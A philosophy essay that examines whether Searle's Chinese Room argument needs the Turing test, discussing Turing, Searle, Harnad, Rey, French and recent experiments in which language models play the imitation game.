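# Can Searle's Chinese Room Argument Do Without the Turing Test?

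## Searle's room and Turing's test

The Chinese room is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. The American philosopher John Searle published it in 1980 to argue that a computer cannot understand language, or have any other mental state, merely by running the right program. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules, written in English, for handling the characters. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle died in 2025. There is still no consensus on whether his argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*.

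Writers usually present the Chinese Room as a case of passing the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to count a machine as intelligent if judges cannot tell it from a person in written conversation. The test has its critics, which raises the questions of whether a flaw in the test would also weaken an argument framed around it, and whether Searle could have framed his argument differently. Searle's and Turing's original papers both differ from the popular versions in ways that affect the answers.

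### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a game. He wrote that if the answer to the original question depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which is absurd.

Turing's game begins with a man and a woman, who answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The interrogator has to work out which of them is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man plays opposite the machine. Most retellings keep only a version of this later game, in which a judge questions a computer and a person and tries to identify the computer.

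Typing separates a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, or in penalizing it for doing badly in beauty competitions. Within those limits, the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

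Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often suppose. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be very bad at passing for a human, so failure proves little. He was interested in success, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Room Argument* points out, he held only that we would have good grounds for attributing thought to a machine that succeeded, and he offered no theory of what thought is. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

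One objection Turing considered is very close to Searle's. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Rather than argue about other people forever, he said, we have a polite convention that everyone thinks. He added that examiners already use something like his game when they question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a winter's day" would do instead, it replies that the line would scan but that nobody wants the comparison. He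 doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up an easy contrivance.

### A computer made of a man and some paper

When Turing wrote, a "computer" could still be a person who did calculations for a living, and he explained digital computers by comparing them to human ones. A human computer must follow a book of rules and has an unlimited supply of paper for calculations. In a digital computer, the store holds what the person would have on paper, including the rules. An executive unit does the individual operations, and a control ensures that the machine carries out the instructions in the right order.

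A machine and a person with a suitable rulebook can each do what the other does, though the person is far slower. Turing used the term "paper machine" for a program written out as instructions that a person carries out with pencil and paper. He used the idea in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, in connection with a chess program. The report's closing paragraphs also contain an early, restricted form of the Turing test, as Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing*. The person who operates a paper machine need not know what the symbols mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing relied on this during the war, when he wrote English-language programs for human computers who helped to decipher German messages without having to know what the programs were doing.

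Turing also argued that, apart from speed and storage, all digital computers are equivalent, because any one of them can imitate any other with the right program. So anyone who thinks a program is enough for a mind must accept that it doesn't matter whether the program is run by an electronic machine or by a clerk with a rulebook and a great deal of time. Searle based his thought experiment on this consequence.

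### Stories about hamburgers

By the late 1970s, some artificial intelligence researchers said their programs already understood some English. Searle used the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale as his example. Their program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) answered questions about short stories.

Such a task is difficult because stories leave things out. Searle (1980) gives two examples in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. In the first, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying his bill. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any human reader will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, though neither story states the answer. The reader fills the gap from general knowledge of restaurants.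 Schank's program stored a representation of that knowledge, called a "script", and used it to produce the answers that a person would give.

Searle first aimed the Chinese room argument at programs that did not come near passing the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as able to answer a few third-person questions about what had happened in a restaurant, in a sentence or two. Turing's interrogator, by contrast, can turn from sonnets to chess and back. Searle said that the programs' limits made no difference, and that the same argument would apply to Terry Winograd's language program SHRDLU, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, and any computer simulation of human mental phenomena.

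Searle objected to strong AI, his name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states because of its program. He had no quarrel with weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather. He took supporters of strong AI to claim both that a machine running Schank's program understands the story and that the program explains how people understand stories. He added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself held this view.

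Schank did use the word "understand", but in a technical sense. In 1978 he explained that his program understood a story if it could build a linked causal chain of conceptualizations representing what took place. The program may well have understood stories in that sense, and Searle's argument does not bear on that claim. Searle meant the ordinary sense, in which an English speaker understands the word "hamburger".

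### The man in the room

Searle tested theories of mind by asking what it would be like if they were true of his own mind. Turing had said that to be certain a machine thinks, one would have to be the machine. Searle's thought experiment puts a man in roughly that position.

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Finally they give him a third batch, with English instructions that tell him which symbols to send back in response. All the rules identify the symbols by their shapes alone, which is what Searle means when he calls the symbols "formal".

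Without telling him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", of the kind Schank's program used, the second a "story", and the third "questions". They call what he sends out "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program".

The same people also give him stories in English and ask him about them in English, and he answers as a native speaker who has read the story. Meanwhile he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody who reads his Chinese answers can tell them from a native speaker's. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good. But although he knows what the English stories are about, he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about, or even that they are stories.

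Searle supposes that readers cannot tell the man's answers from a person's, which goes well beyond anything Schank had built. This standard is much like the one in Turing's game, but the questions are still about a story, as in Schank's work. Searle does not describe an interrogator who asks about any topic. Later versions of the thought experiment, including some of his own, say explicitly that the man passes the Turing test.

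Many retellings drop the English stories, but these let Searle compare two cases within one person. His intelligence, eyesight and diligence are the same in both cases, and the answers are equally good, so none of these can account for the difference in understanding. In the Chinese case he has everything the program could supply, yet he understands nothing. Since Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

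Searle was more guarded about whether the program explains human understanding. A person who understands English might also, at some level, be shuffling formal symbols, and understanding might come from doing more of it. Searle found this incredible but said that he had not shown it to be false. The room is meant to show that a program is not enough for understanding. Someone could accept everything he claims about it and still think that programs are part of what explains human minds.

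Several of Searle's critics had objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed that it does, as he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But his argument needed only a clear case of no understanding, and he understood no Chinese at all. He considered it a harmless figure of speech to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, since we extend our own purposes to our tools. He thought strong AI would not be worth discussing if it claimed only that computers understand in this sense.

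### What the man lacks

Searle argues that the man has syntax without semantics. Syntax means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols stand for. The rules refer to symbols only by their shapes, so the man can follow a rule for sending out one squiggle when he receives another without learning that either has to do with restaurants.

Searle also puts the point in terms of intentionality, the philosophical term for the property of being about something. The term has no special connection to intending. Beliefs and desires have this property, as does a thought about a hamburger, unlike a vague anxiety with no object. Searle argues that the man's Chinese answers are about hamburgers only for the people who read them.

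If Searle is right, his argument also undermines views outside computer science. Functionalism, which philosophers had developed over the two decades before his paper, is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. A doorstop is a doorstop because of what it does, and it can be wood or rubber. Similarly, pain might be whatever state bodily damage typically causes and creatures try to escape. Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which mental states are computational states, so any hardware running the right program has them. That implies strong AI, so an argument that refutes strong AI also refutes computationalism. The argument is less of a threat to other functionalists, at least if they think the causal roles involve more than running a program.

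Opinions differ sharply about how much damage Searle did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Julian Baggini, who wrote that many would say functionalism has never recovered, and Daniel Dennett, who called the argument "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what it calls the narrow argument, which draws only on the room, from Searle's larger claims about syntax and semantics. Put almost in the encyclopedia's words, it runs:

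1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese, C, such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A "computing system" is anything that can run a program, including a person. Without the paper machine, the man would not be an example of what line 1 describes, and his ignorance would be irrelevant. Line 1 makes a claim about every system that runs C, so one exception refutes it.

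Line 2 has to hold for any program a defender of strong AI might propose. Showing that he could run Schank's program without learning Chinese would not help Searle if a better program would have taught him. Searle therefore says that the man can have any formal program and will still understand nothing. Line 2 also contains the word "could", because nobody has run such a program by hand and Searle is asking what would happen if someone did. Line 1 must therefore cover possible cases as well as actual ones, or the two lines would not conflict.

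The word "system" is a weaker point in the argument. According to line 1, the system that runs the program understands, but line 2 is about the man. If the system is something larger than the man, his lack of understanding may not settle whether the system understands. The systems reply is based on this possibility.

None of the three lines mentions the Turing test, but the encyclopedia defines a "program for Chinese" as a program for conversing fluently in Chinese. Schank's program would not have met that definition.

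## What the Turing test contributes to the argument

Writers draw two conclusions from the Chinese room. The first is that something could pass the Turing test and understand nothing, so passing does not prove understanding. The second is that no program is enough for understanding, whatever runs it. Searle drew both, and summaries tend not to separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, reports his view that programming a computer could not produce real understanding, and continues, "Hence the 'Turing Test' is inadequate." The inference from the second conclusion to the first needs more support than it usually gets.

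Neither conclusion implies the other. Suppose one program fools every judge with a huge stock of evasions, while a different program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Passing the Turing test would then not prove understanding, but strong AI would still be true.

The Turing test could be a good test even if no program is enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, this might be so if the laws of nature prevented any programmed computer from keeping up the imitation. Every computer would then fail, so no computer without a mind would be judged to have one by passing the test. Searle therefore needs some reason to think that computers could pass before his argument counts against the test. Without one, his argument could at most undermine Turing's confidence that they will.

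The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, comes to much the same view. In his encyclopedia entry *Chinese Room Argument* (2005), he argues that although Searle thought he had shown the test to be invalid, he had shown only that it would be invalid if a purely computational system could pass it. If passing takes more than computation, as Harnad suspects, a pass may still be good evidence of a mind.

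If no program is enough for understanding, and some program could pass the Turing test, then something could run that program and pass without understanding anything. The conclusion about the test therefore depends on the extra premise that some program could pass. The conclusion about programs does not follow from the conclusion about the test, because one system that passed without understanding would discredit the test but would show only that the program it ran is not enough for understanding.

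### Any program at all

Behaviour enters the narrow argument only through the phrase "program for Chinese", which restricts it to programs for conversing fluently. Without that restriction, the argument runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program P such that any computing system that runs P thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. For any program P, I could run P without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
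3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion still follows from line 1, that strong AI needs at least one program that never fails to give understanding, and line 2, that every program can fail to give it.

This version is better than the original in one respect. Turing allowed that a thinking machine might be bad at passing for a person, and plenty of people can understand a language that they cannot converse in. A program might likewise give an understanding of Chinese without fluent conversation. Strong AI would then be true, but an argument restricted to fluent programs would have overlooked the program that made it true. However, line 2 must now hold for every possible program, though nobody would dispute it for most of them, such as programs that calculate wages.

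Line 2 also assumes that a person could run any program. Turing's claim that any digital computer can imitate any other, given enough time and storage, makes this assumption plausible, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Sprevak as one critic of it.

Searle himself made the general claim in 1980, and his reason for it doesn't depend on how good the man's answers are. He argued that following rules for the shapes of symbols doesn't give the man any understanding of what they mean.

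Without the Turing test, though, a defender of strong AI can agree that a man running Schank's program learns no Chinese but reply that it was the wrong program, and can repeat this reply each time Searle brings in a better one. If the program passes the test, nobody can object that its answers are poor. It also meets a standard that many defenders of strong AI had accepted.

Without the test, Searle has to rely on the fact that all programs are formal. The reader must accept that no arrangement of formal rules would produce understanding, including arrangements nobody has thought of. This is harder to picture than one man with a very good rulebook. I suspect many readers accept the argument because they picture the rulebook and take it to be the best possible program.

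That would be a mistake, because two programs can give the same answers by different methods, and a defender of strong AI may think that only one of them gives understanding. Passing the Turing test deals with the complaint that P behaved badly, but not the complaint that P worked in the wrong way. Searle's general claim, if true, deals with both. Anyone who responds to that claim by saying P was the wrong program has to say what the right one would be like, and explain why a man who ran it would not be a counterexample too.

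A defender of strong AI might retreat to the weaker claim that electronic computers running the right program may in fact understand, even if an imaginary man running it would not. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, says that this is not strong AI. Strong AI claims that computers with the right programs must be thinking, not just that they might be, because running the program is all there is to thinking. An imagined exception is therefore enough to refute this claim.

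The weaker claim is that, as an empirical matter, the machines we build will understand whenever they converse as if they did. This claim survives the imagined exception, and the test could be evidence for it. But it gives up a good deal because, as Harnad (2001) points out in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, anyone who says that the computer is the right kind of thing to run the program and that Searle is the wrong kind has conceded that the hardware matters after all.

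### What Searle said about the test

Searle's remarks about the test do not fit together easily. In 1980, soon after describing the room, he explained that he was claiming that no formal principles would be sufficient. He wrote that it was "not the point at all" that different machines can have the same inputs and outputs while working on different formal principles. Yet later in the same paper he called the adequacy of the Turing test "one of the points at issue".

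Searle made the later remark while answering the systems reply. He asked what reason anyone had to believe that the whole system understood Chinese. As far as he could tell, the only reason was that the man had a program and could pass the test. But the man passes in both English and Chinese, and Searle thought the man understood only the English. Insisting that he must understand both because he passes in both would beg the question. Searle attacks the test here because his opponents rely on it as evidence.

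Defenders of the systems reply can accuse Searle of begging the question in turn. His example of passing the Turing test without understanding is the room itself, and it is an example only if nothing in the room understands Chinese. The man's ignorance of Chinese does not establish that if the whole system passed the test. Using the room to show that passing the test is not enough for understanding is therefore no easier than using it to show that running a program is not enough, because both require a step from the man's lack of understanding to the system's.

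Near the end of the paper, Searle calls the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic and operationalistic" and blames it for a wider confusion. Behaviourism is the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Operationalism defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. Searle thinks these ideas linger in artificial intelligence and encourage researchers to infer mental states from human-like outputs. He points out that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality. The charge is harsh on Turing, who claimed only that passing the test would give us good grounds for attributing thought. It better fits those who believed that having a mind meant nothing more than being able to pass.

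In later versions of the argument, the test is part of the view attributed to Searle's opponents. Harnad found three tenets of strong AI in Searle's presentations from 1980 to 1990: the mind is a computer program, the brain is irrelevant, and the Turing test is decisive. Stated this way, the test is a separate thesis that someone could drop while keeping the other two.

Searle also treats the two claims separately in his 1990 *Scientific American* article. He says some researchers believe they are creating minds by designing the right programs, and believe "furthermore" that they have a test for success. The test he describes is much narrower than Turing's because it applies to one ability at a time. By this test, if an expert cannot distinguish a computer's performance from that of a person who can add, or who understands Chinese, then the computer has that ability too.

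By 1990, the conversation in the room has also moved beyond questions about a story. The people outside ask the man for his favourite colour and, by following the rules, he replies without knowing it that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot. Searle says that the man satisfies the Turing test for understanding Chinese. But when Searle states the point of the thought experiment, he leaves out the test and mentions only running a program.

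By 1999, Searle had made the Turing test part of the thesis he was attacking. In a summary from that year, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he defined strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer that satisfied the Turing test would necessarily have a mind. In the same summary, the program enables the man to pass the test without understanding a word of Chinese.

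Taken strictly, this definition makes strong AI easier to refute. If the thesis is that every program that passes the Turing test gives a mind to whatever runs it, one counterexample refutes it, and Searle's rulebook might be one. If the thesis is only that some program gives a mind to whatever runs it, Searle has to show that no program does.

In *The Turing Test*, Searle (2008) discusses different ways of interpreting a pass and accepts it as a sign of successful simulation. If an expert cannot distinguish the machine's performance from a competent person's, the machine has imitated the person successfully. Searle says the test seems "trivially right" when understood this way, and a supporter of weak AI could use it.

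In 2010, in another passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Searle restated his argument without naming the test. He wrote that we can say what it is for two systems to run the same program without mentioning what either is made of, and that this leaves out the biological powers by which brains cause cognition. The program in his example still simulates the behaviour of a Chinese speaker, but the argument does not rely on judges or on anyone's failure to tell the program from a speaker. His reason for the conclusion about programs was still that syntax does not supply semantics, as it had been for thirty years.

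### Finding the right program

According to Harnad, the Turing test keeps coming up because computationalists need it, since their theory does not tell anyone which program is the right one. Many computationalists would offer the test if asked how to recognize the right program, though Harnad writes in his 2005 entry that it is "not strictly a tenet of computationalism".

Harnad also explains why they would give this answer. He thinks of cognitive science as reverse engineering, which means finding out how something works by building a copy of it. Someone who builds a copy of a duck can compare it with a real duck in structure, inside and out, and in function, such as how it walks, swims and quacks. Computationalists have said that the hardware is irrelevant, so they can judge a copy only by its function. Turing's test covers only typed conversation, which is like testing only whether the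 duck quacks, but conversation draws on far more of a human's abilities than quacking does of a duck's.

To pass the test as Harnad describes it, a candidate must be able to correspond with anyone, about anything, for a lifetime if need be, without ever revealing that it is a machine. But he does not think that passing would guarantee a mind or that failing would rule one out. He rewrites the tenet about the test to say only that there is no stronger empirical test, at least for a computationalist.

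On this account, the Turing test selects the program, and the man in the room then examines it. As Harnad recognizes, the room counts against the tenets only in combination, so one of them could be false and the others true. A defender of strong AI will naturally want to give up the test, which seems to leave the most important part of the theory intact. There would still be a right program, but passing the test would not be the way to recognize it.

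Harnad takes Searle's conclusion, in its modest form, to be that a computer that passed the Turing test would not understand. He thinks people accept this conclusion when they say that the test is too weak, that no computer could pass it, or that the hardware matters.

I don't think this is true of people who find the test too weak. They accept Searle's conclusion that a computer could pass the test without understanding. But they can still believe that some computers that passed would understand, and they need not accept his further conclusion that no program is enough for understanding.

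The philosopher Georges Rey has defended a position of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1986 he called Turing's original test insufficient for intelligence and understanding, and that in 2002 he accused Searle of wrongly attributing behaviourism's "blackbox" character to functionalism. Functionalists, unlike behaviourists, care how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Rey favours a theory on which thinking consists of computations on representations. On this theory, passing the Turing test is not enough for thought, and understanding a language does not consist in consulting a conversation manual.

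Rey sketches what the right program would have to do. His "modest mind" perceives, makes deductive and inductive inferences, and decides what to do based on its goals and its picture of the world. It handles a natural language by translating into and out of its own internal representations. This is a much better reply than only saying that P was the wrong program. If the man in the room had only been looking up answers, Rey could say that no functionalist ever expected him, or the room, to understand.

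But Searle can apply his argument to Rey's program too. The man could follow formal rules for inference, decisions and translation into an internal code, and he would presumably still learn no Chinese. Only perception is a problem, since it requires connections to the world that a man in a closed room lacks. Rey combined his complaint about the test with a version of the systems reply and the demand for a robot's body. He needed at least one of these two additions, because a better account of how the program works internally does not by itself explain why the man's ignorance should not matter.

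Other functionalists have been less keen to distance themselves from behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) reports that defenders of functionalism are often inclined to reply that if they discovered their best friend's head was full of little people doing the work of a brain, they would not think the friend any less intelligent. On this view, which Block wanted to refute, differences inside a head are irrelevant to intelligence if they don't affect what the person does or would do.

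Functionalists who give this reply cannot object that a program with exactly the right behaviour works in the wrong way. Against them, Searle needs only one program with the right actual and potential behaviour, if he can show that something ran it without understanding. Against Rey, he needs the general claim about all programs. How much the Turing test contributes therefore depends on which functionalist Searle is arguing with.

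### How we know that anyone understands

The other minds reply, which Searle heard at Yale, relies on the Turing test more than any other objection does. According to this reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer can pass the same behavioural tests, anyone who attributes understanding to people must also attribute it to the computer. Turing had made a similar point when he wrote of the polite convention that everyone thinks.

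Searle thought the objection was worth only a short answer. He said the problem is what I am attributing to other people when I say they have cognitive states, not how I know that they have them. I cannot be attributing just computational processes and their output, because these can exist without the cognitive state. He also thought it was no answer to "feign anesthesia", or pretend that we have no inner lives to explain. Cognitive science assumes that minds are real and knowable, just as physics assumes that physical objects are.

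This seems to me a correct defence of the conclusion about programs, as far as it goes. Whether a program is enough for understanding does not depend on how an observer would find out. But Searle assumes that the processes and the output can exist without understanding, and the room is supposed to be the example. The other minds theorist will ask how he knows there is no understanding in the room, since all the behaviour suggests there is.

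According to the other minds reply, behaviour is the only evidence we can have of another's mental states. Harnad disagrees. Normally I cannot check whether anyone else has a mental state, because I cannot become them. But if mental states are computational states, and any hardware will do, then I can run the program myself and see whether I understand. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope", and it gives us evidence that does not come from behaviour. It works only against theories on which the hardware is irrelevant. I cannot use it on my neighbours, so finding no understanding in the room gives me no reason to doubt that they understand me. Its weakness is that the man can examine only his own mind, while supporters of the systems reply attribute the understanding to the whole system.

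The critics have a stronger case against Searle's conclusion about the test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection, if extraterrestrials arrived and talked to us, our evidence that they understood would be the same as our evidence about each other, and a robot might provide it too. Our assumptions about our own species cannot settle the matter, since people sometimes assume things that are false. Perhaps we attribute minds to one another because it helps us predict what people will do and get on with them. These practical reasons could also apply to computers, and the encyclopedia notes that Dennett has argued along similar lines.

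However, Searle thought that behaviour was only part of our evidence for attributing mental states. We find it natural to attribute them to apes and dogs, he said, because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. He agreed that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

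Searle and Turing both thought that the right behaviour would give us a reason to attribute a mind. They differ over whether a judge should reconsider after learning that the successful player was a programmed computer. Turing's proposal gives the judge no reason to do so. Searle thinks the judge should, but only because he has already concluded that no program is enough for understanding. His case against the test rests on that conclusion, so he cannot use the test's failure to support it.

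His answer also leaves open what, apart from behaviour, we attribute to people when we say they understand. In later work he connected understanding with consciousness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties with this. We say that toddlers and dogs understand some of what we tell them, though we know little about their experience. Or suppose I ask you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you say 12, but you consciously experienced hearing me ask for the sum of 10 and 14. If understanding depends on conscious experience, you misunderstood the question even though you answered it correctly.

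Philosophers use the word "zombies" for imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. If understanding requires consciousness, nobody could tell which English speakers were zombies and which understood English. Predators and mates could not have told them apart either, so it is hard to see how evolution could have favoured the ones who understood.

Harnad accepts the connection with consciousness and thinks the whole argument depends on it. The man's report that he understands no Chinese is evidence only if understanding is a state that people can notice in themselves. A critic could reply that the man understands Chinese unconsciously. Harnad thinks Searle has no defence against this change in the meaning of "understand", but doesn't need one. Someone who cannot recall a phone number may still be able to dial it, and we are happy to say they knew it.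 But writing to a pen pal for a lifetime with no idea what the letters are about would be more like sleepwalking, and Harnad says this is not what we mean by understanding a language. A critic who does mean this will not be persuaded by the man's report, whether or not the man's answers would pass the Turing test.

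## Whether a rulebook could pass the test

Most critics grant Searle that a man with a rulebook could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, but dispute the conclusion he draws. French (2000), in *The Chinese Room*, argues that they should not grant this, because no such room is possible.

French says we would be right to stop someone who began an argument by asking us to assume that cows are as big as the moon. Some false assumptions are harmless, such as a working week of 30 hours, and French does not try to say exactly which ones are. But he thinks a premise must be more than logically possible if we hope to learn about the real world from it, especially if we can show that the laws of nature rule it out.

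### Flugblogs and Coca-Cola

French thinks a well-prepared interrogator could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. She would use what he calls "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. Before the test, she would ask a sample of English speakers a long list of these questions and record the range of answers. She would then ask both candidates the same questions and identify the person as the one whose answers fit the sample better.

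Some of the questions are about invented words. One is how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of air-filled bags worn on the feet to cross swamps. Another is whether "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear better than a glamorous film star. These words aren't in any dictionary, but people's ratings follow a pattern because English speakers have grown up with roughly the same sounds and associations. Other questions involve rating dry leaves as hiding places, or purses as weapons.

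French also asks which sensation is closer to that of a mouthful of Coca-Cola, a foot with pins and needles or a head drenched in cold water. He reports that people overwhelmingly choose the pins and needles. A programmer who had read his paper could add that answer to a database, but the number of similar questions is endless. French concludes that a machine would need a body very like ours to answer them as we do. A robot with eyes on its knees, even a highly intelligent one, would have detectably odd associations with praying in church or wearing trousers.

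French argues that the same questions would expose the man in the room. In his Chinese example, the last character of a question is drawn suggestively but legibly, and the question asks whether that character would embarrass a very shy young woman. Anyone who reads Chinese can answer at a glance, but the rulebook would need to cover every legible distortion of every character. French complains that Searle never explains how the rules got into the room, and that they would need essentially infinite space, which no real computer has.

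The complaint about space is the weaker of the two. A finite set of rules can handle an unlimited number of questions, as the rules of addition do with sums, so French's point counts mainly against a book that lists its answers. The distorted character would not be a problem for a machine in Turing's game either, since everyone there types. French also asks whether it is easier to make an O or an X look like a cloud, and that question could be typed. His question about where the rules come from was a good one, and in 2000 nobody had a convincing answer.

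Robert Damper made a related complaint in 2001. He said that a program able to pass the Turing test was so far beyond existing technology "as to amount to science fiction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He doubted that anyone could learn from such a fanciful case. He argued that only common sense could resolve the paradoxes it raised, and that quantum mechanics has shown how fallible common sense is.

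### Who needs the program

Searle took the program from his opponents, though French and Damper both treat it as his own assumption. The narrow argument is a reductio ad absurdum, in which one assumes a view in order to derive something false from it. Its first line assumes strong AI, and the program is part of what strong AI claims, so anyone who replies that there could be no such program is disagreeing with strong AI. Similarly, someone arguing against moon-sized cows might begin by supposing that there were some.

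French partly accepts this. He calls it ironic that the impossibility of the room would prove Searle right about traditional artificial intelligence, which works with explicit symbols and rules. But he objects to how Searle reaches that conclusion, because he thinks the argument should end as soon as we see that the rulebook would fail. Damper returned to the argument in a 2006 paper, cited by the encyclopedia, that reconstructs it as a five-step reductio using the logic of possibility and necessity.

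Suppose French is right that no program could pass the Turing test. If strong AI requires a program that converses fluently, and fluency requires the ability to answer questions like his, then strong AI is false and Searle did not need the room to refute it. But if strong AI requires only that some program produce understanding, however badly it converses, then French's argument does not refute it, and Searle would still need his general claim about all programs.

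French's argument is a bigger problem for Searle's case against the Turing test, because that case depends on the possibility of passing without understanding. If a machine needed a humanlike life to pass, the test might be as good as Turing hoped.

French considers getting the rules for the room from a robot that might live among people as a Chinese person does, generating rules as it went. Someone could then give the rules to the man. French replies that this only moves the problem, because building the robot would amount to building a machine that could pass the Turing test. That is true, but it doesn't help strong AI. If a computer could control such a robot, the man could work from its program and stored records. If no computer could, strong AI has no program for passing the test, with or without a robot.

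Damper's complaint is more troubling for the second line of the argument. Strong AI may supply the program, but Searle still has to judge what running it would be like, which is hard when nobody can describe the program. In 2001 the available examples were mostly descendants of programs like Schank's. Since then, people have built programs that converse fluently on almost any subject, and we know in detail what running one involves.

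### Language models take the test

The new programs are language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of writing and produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Earlier programs had done badly. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition held from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in a three-player game. No program met that standard, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

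In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed the Turing test. Their participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used this persona, judges chose it as the person in 73 per cent of its games, according to La Nación's newspaper report on the study, *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica*. They chose Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, also with a persona, 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Both models were easier to identify without the persona.

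*PNAS* published the study in May 2026 with a new experiment, in which 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges correctly identified GPT-5 in 41 per cent of its games and LLaMA in 44 per cent, so both models still did better than chance. Temtsin and colleagues point out that GPT-5's margin was narrower than GPT-4.5's had been, and that either the extra time or the change of model might explain this. LLaMA's result suggests that time was not the main factor, since judges picked it about as often in the long games as in the short ones.

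Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. They set no time limit and gave each of 37 judges one game with GPT-4-Turbo and a person. Only one judge chose wrongly, and the games lasted about 14 minutes on average. Another 37 judges played Turing's original game, with a man and a woman. They were right only 16 times, and their games took about 24 minutes. GPT-4-Turbo fooled judges far less often than the man did, so it failed by Turing's own standard.

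Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may apply to other language models. However, they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, which is very different from the slangy persona. Because the studies differ in model, instructions and time limit, they do not show which of these caused the different results.

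A Finnish test had no time limit either, and its judges did little better than chance. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people question another person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, with the two sets of answers shown side by side. The researchers expected the judges to identify the model, which had probably been trained on far less Finnish than English, and on very little everyday Finnish. Instead, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. In 23 exchanges, judges explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two.

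Thirty-six judges are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell people from the model. The model also had some help, because its instructions gave the length of the human's answer for it to match. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but participants spent part of that time answering questions, and each judge asked only about five.

### What a short test leaves open

These tests are much easier than the one Searle needs for his claim about Turing. In his story, no reader ever detects that the man doesn't know Chinese, and Harnad's version of the test lasts a lifetime. A program that answers five questions convincingly may still fail on the five-hundredth. The judges also had little preparation, whereas French's interrogator would have surveyed the population beforehand. In Jones and Bergen's study, according to La Nación, the judges paid more attention to tone and everyday expressions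 than to knowledge or reasoning.

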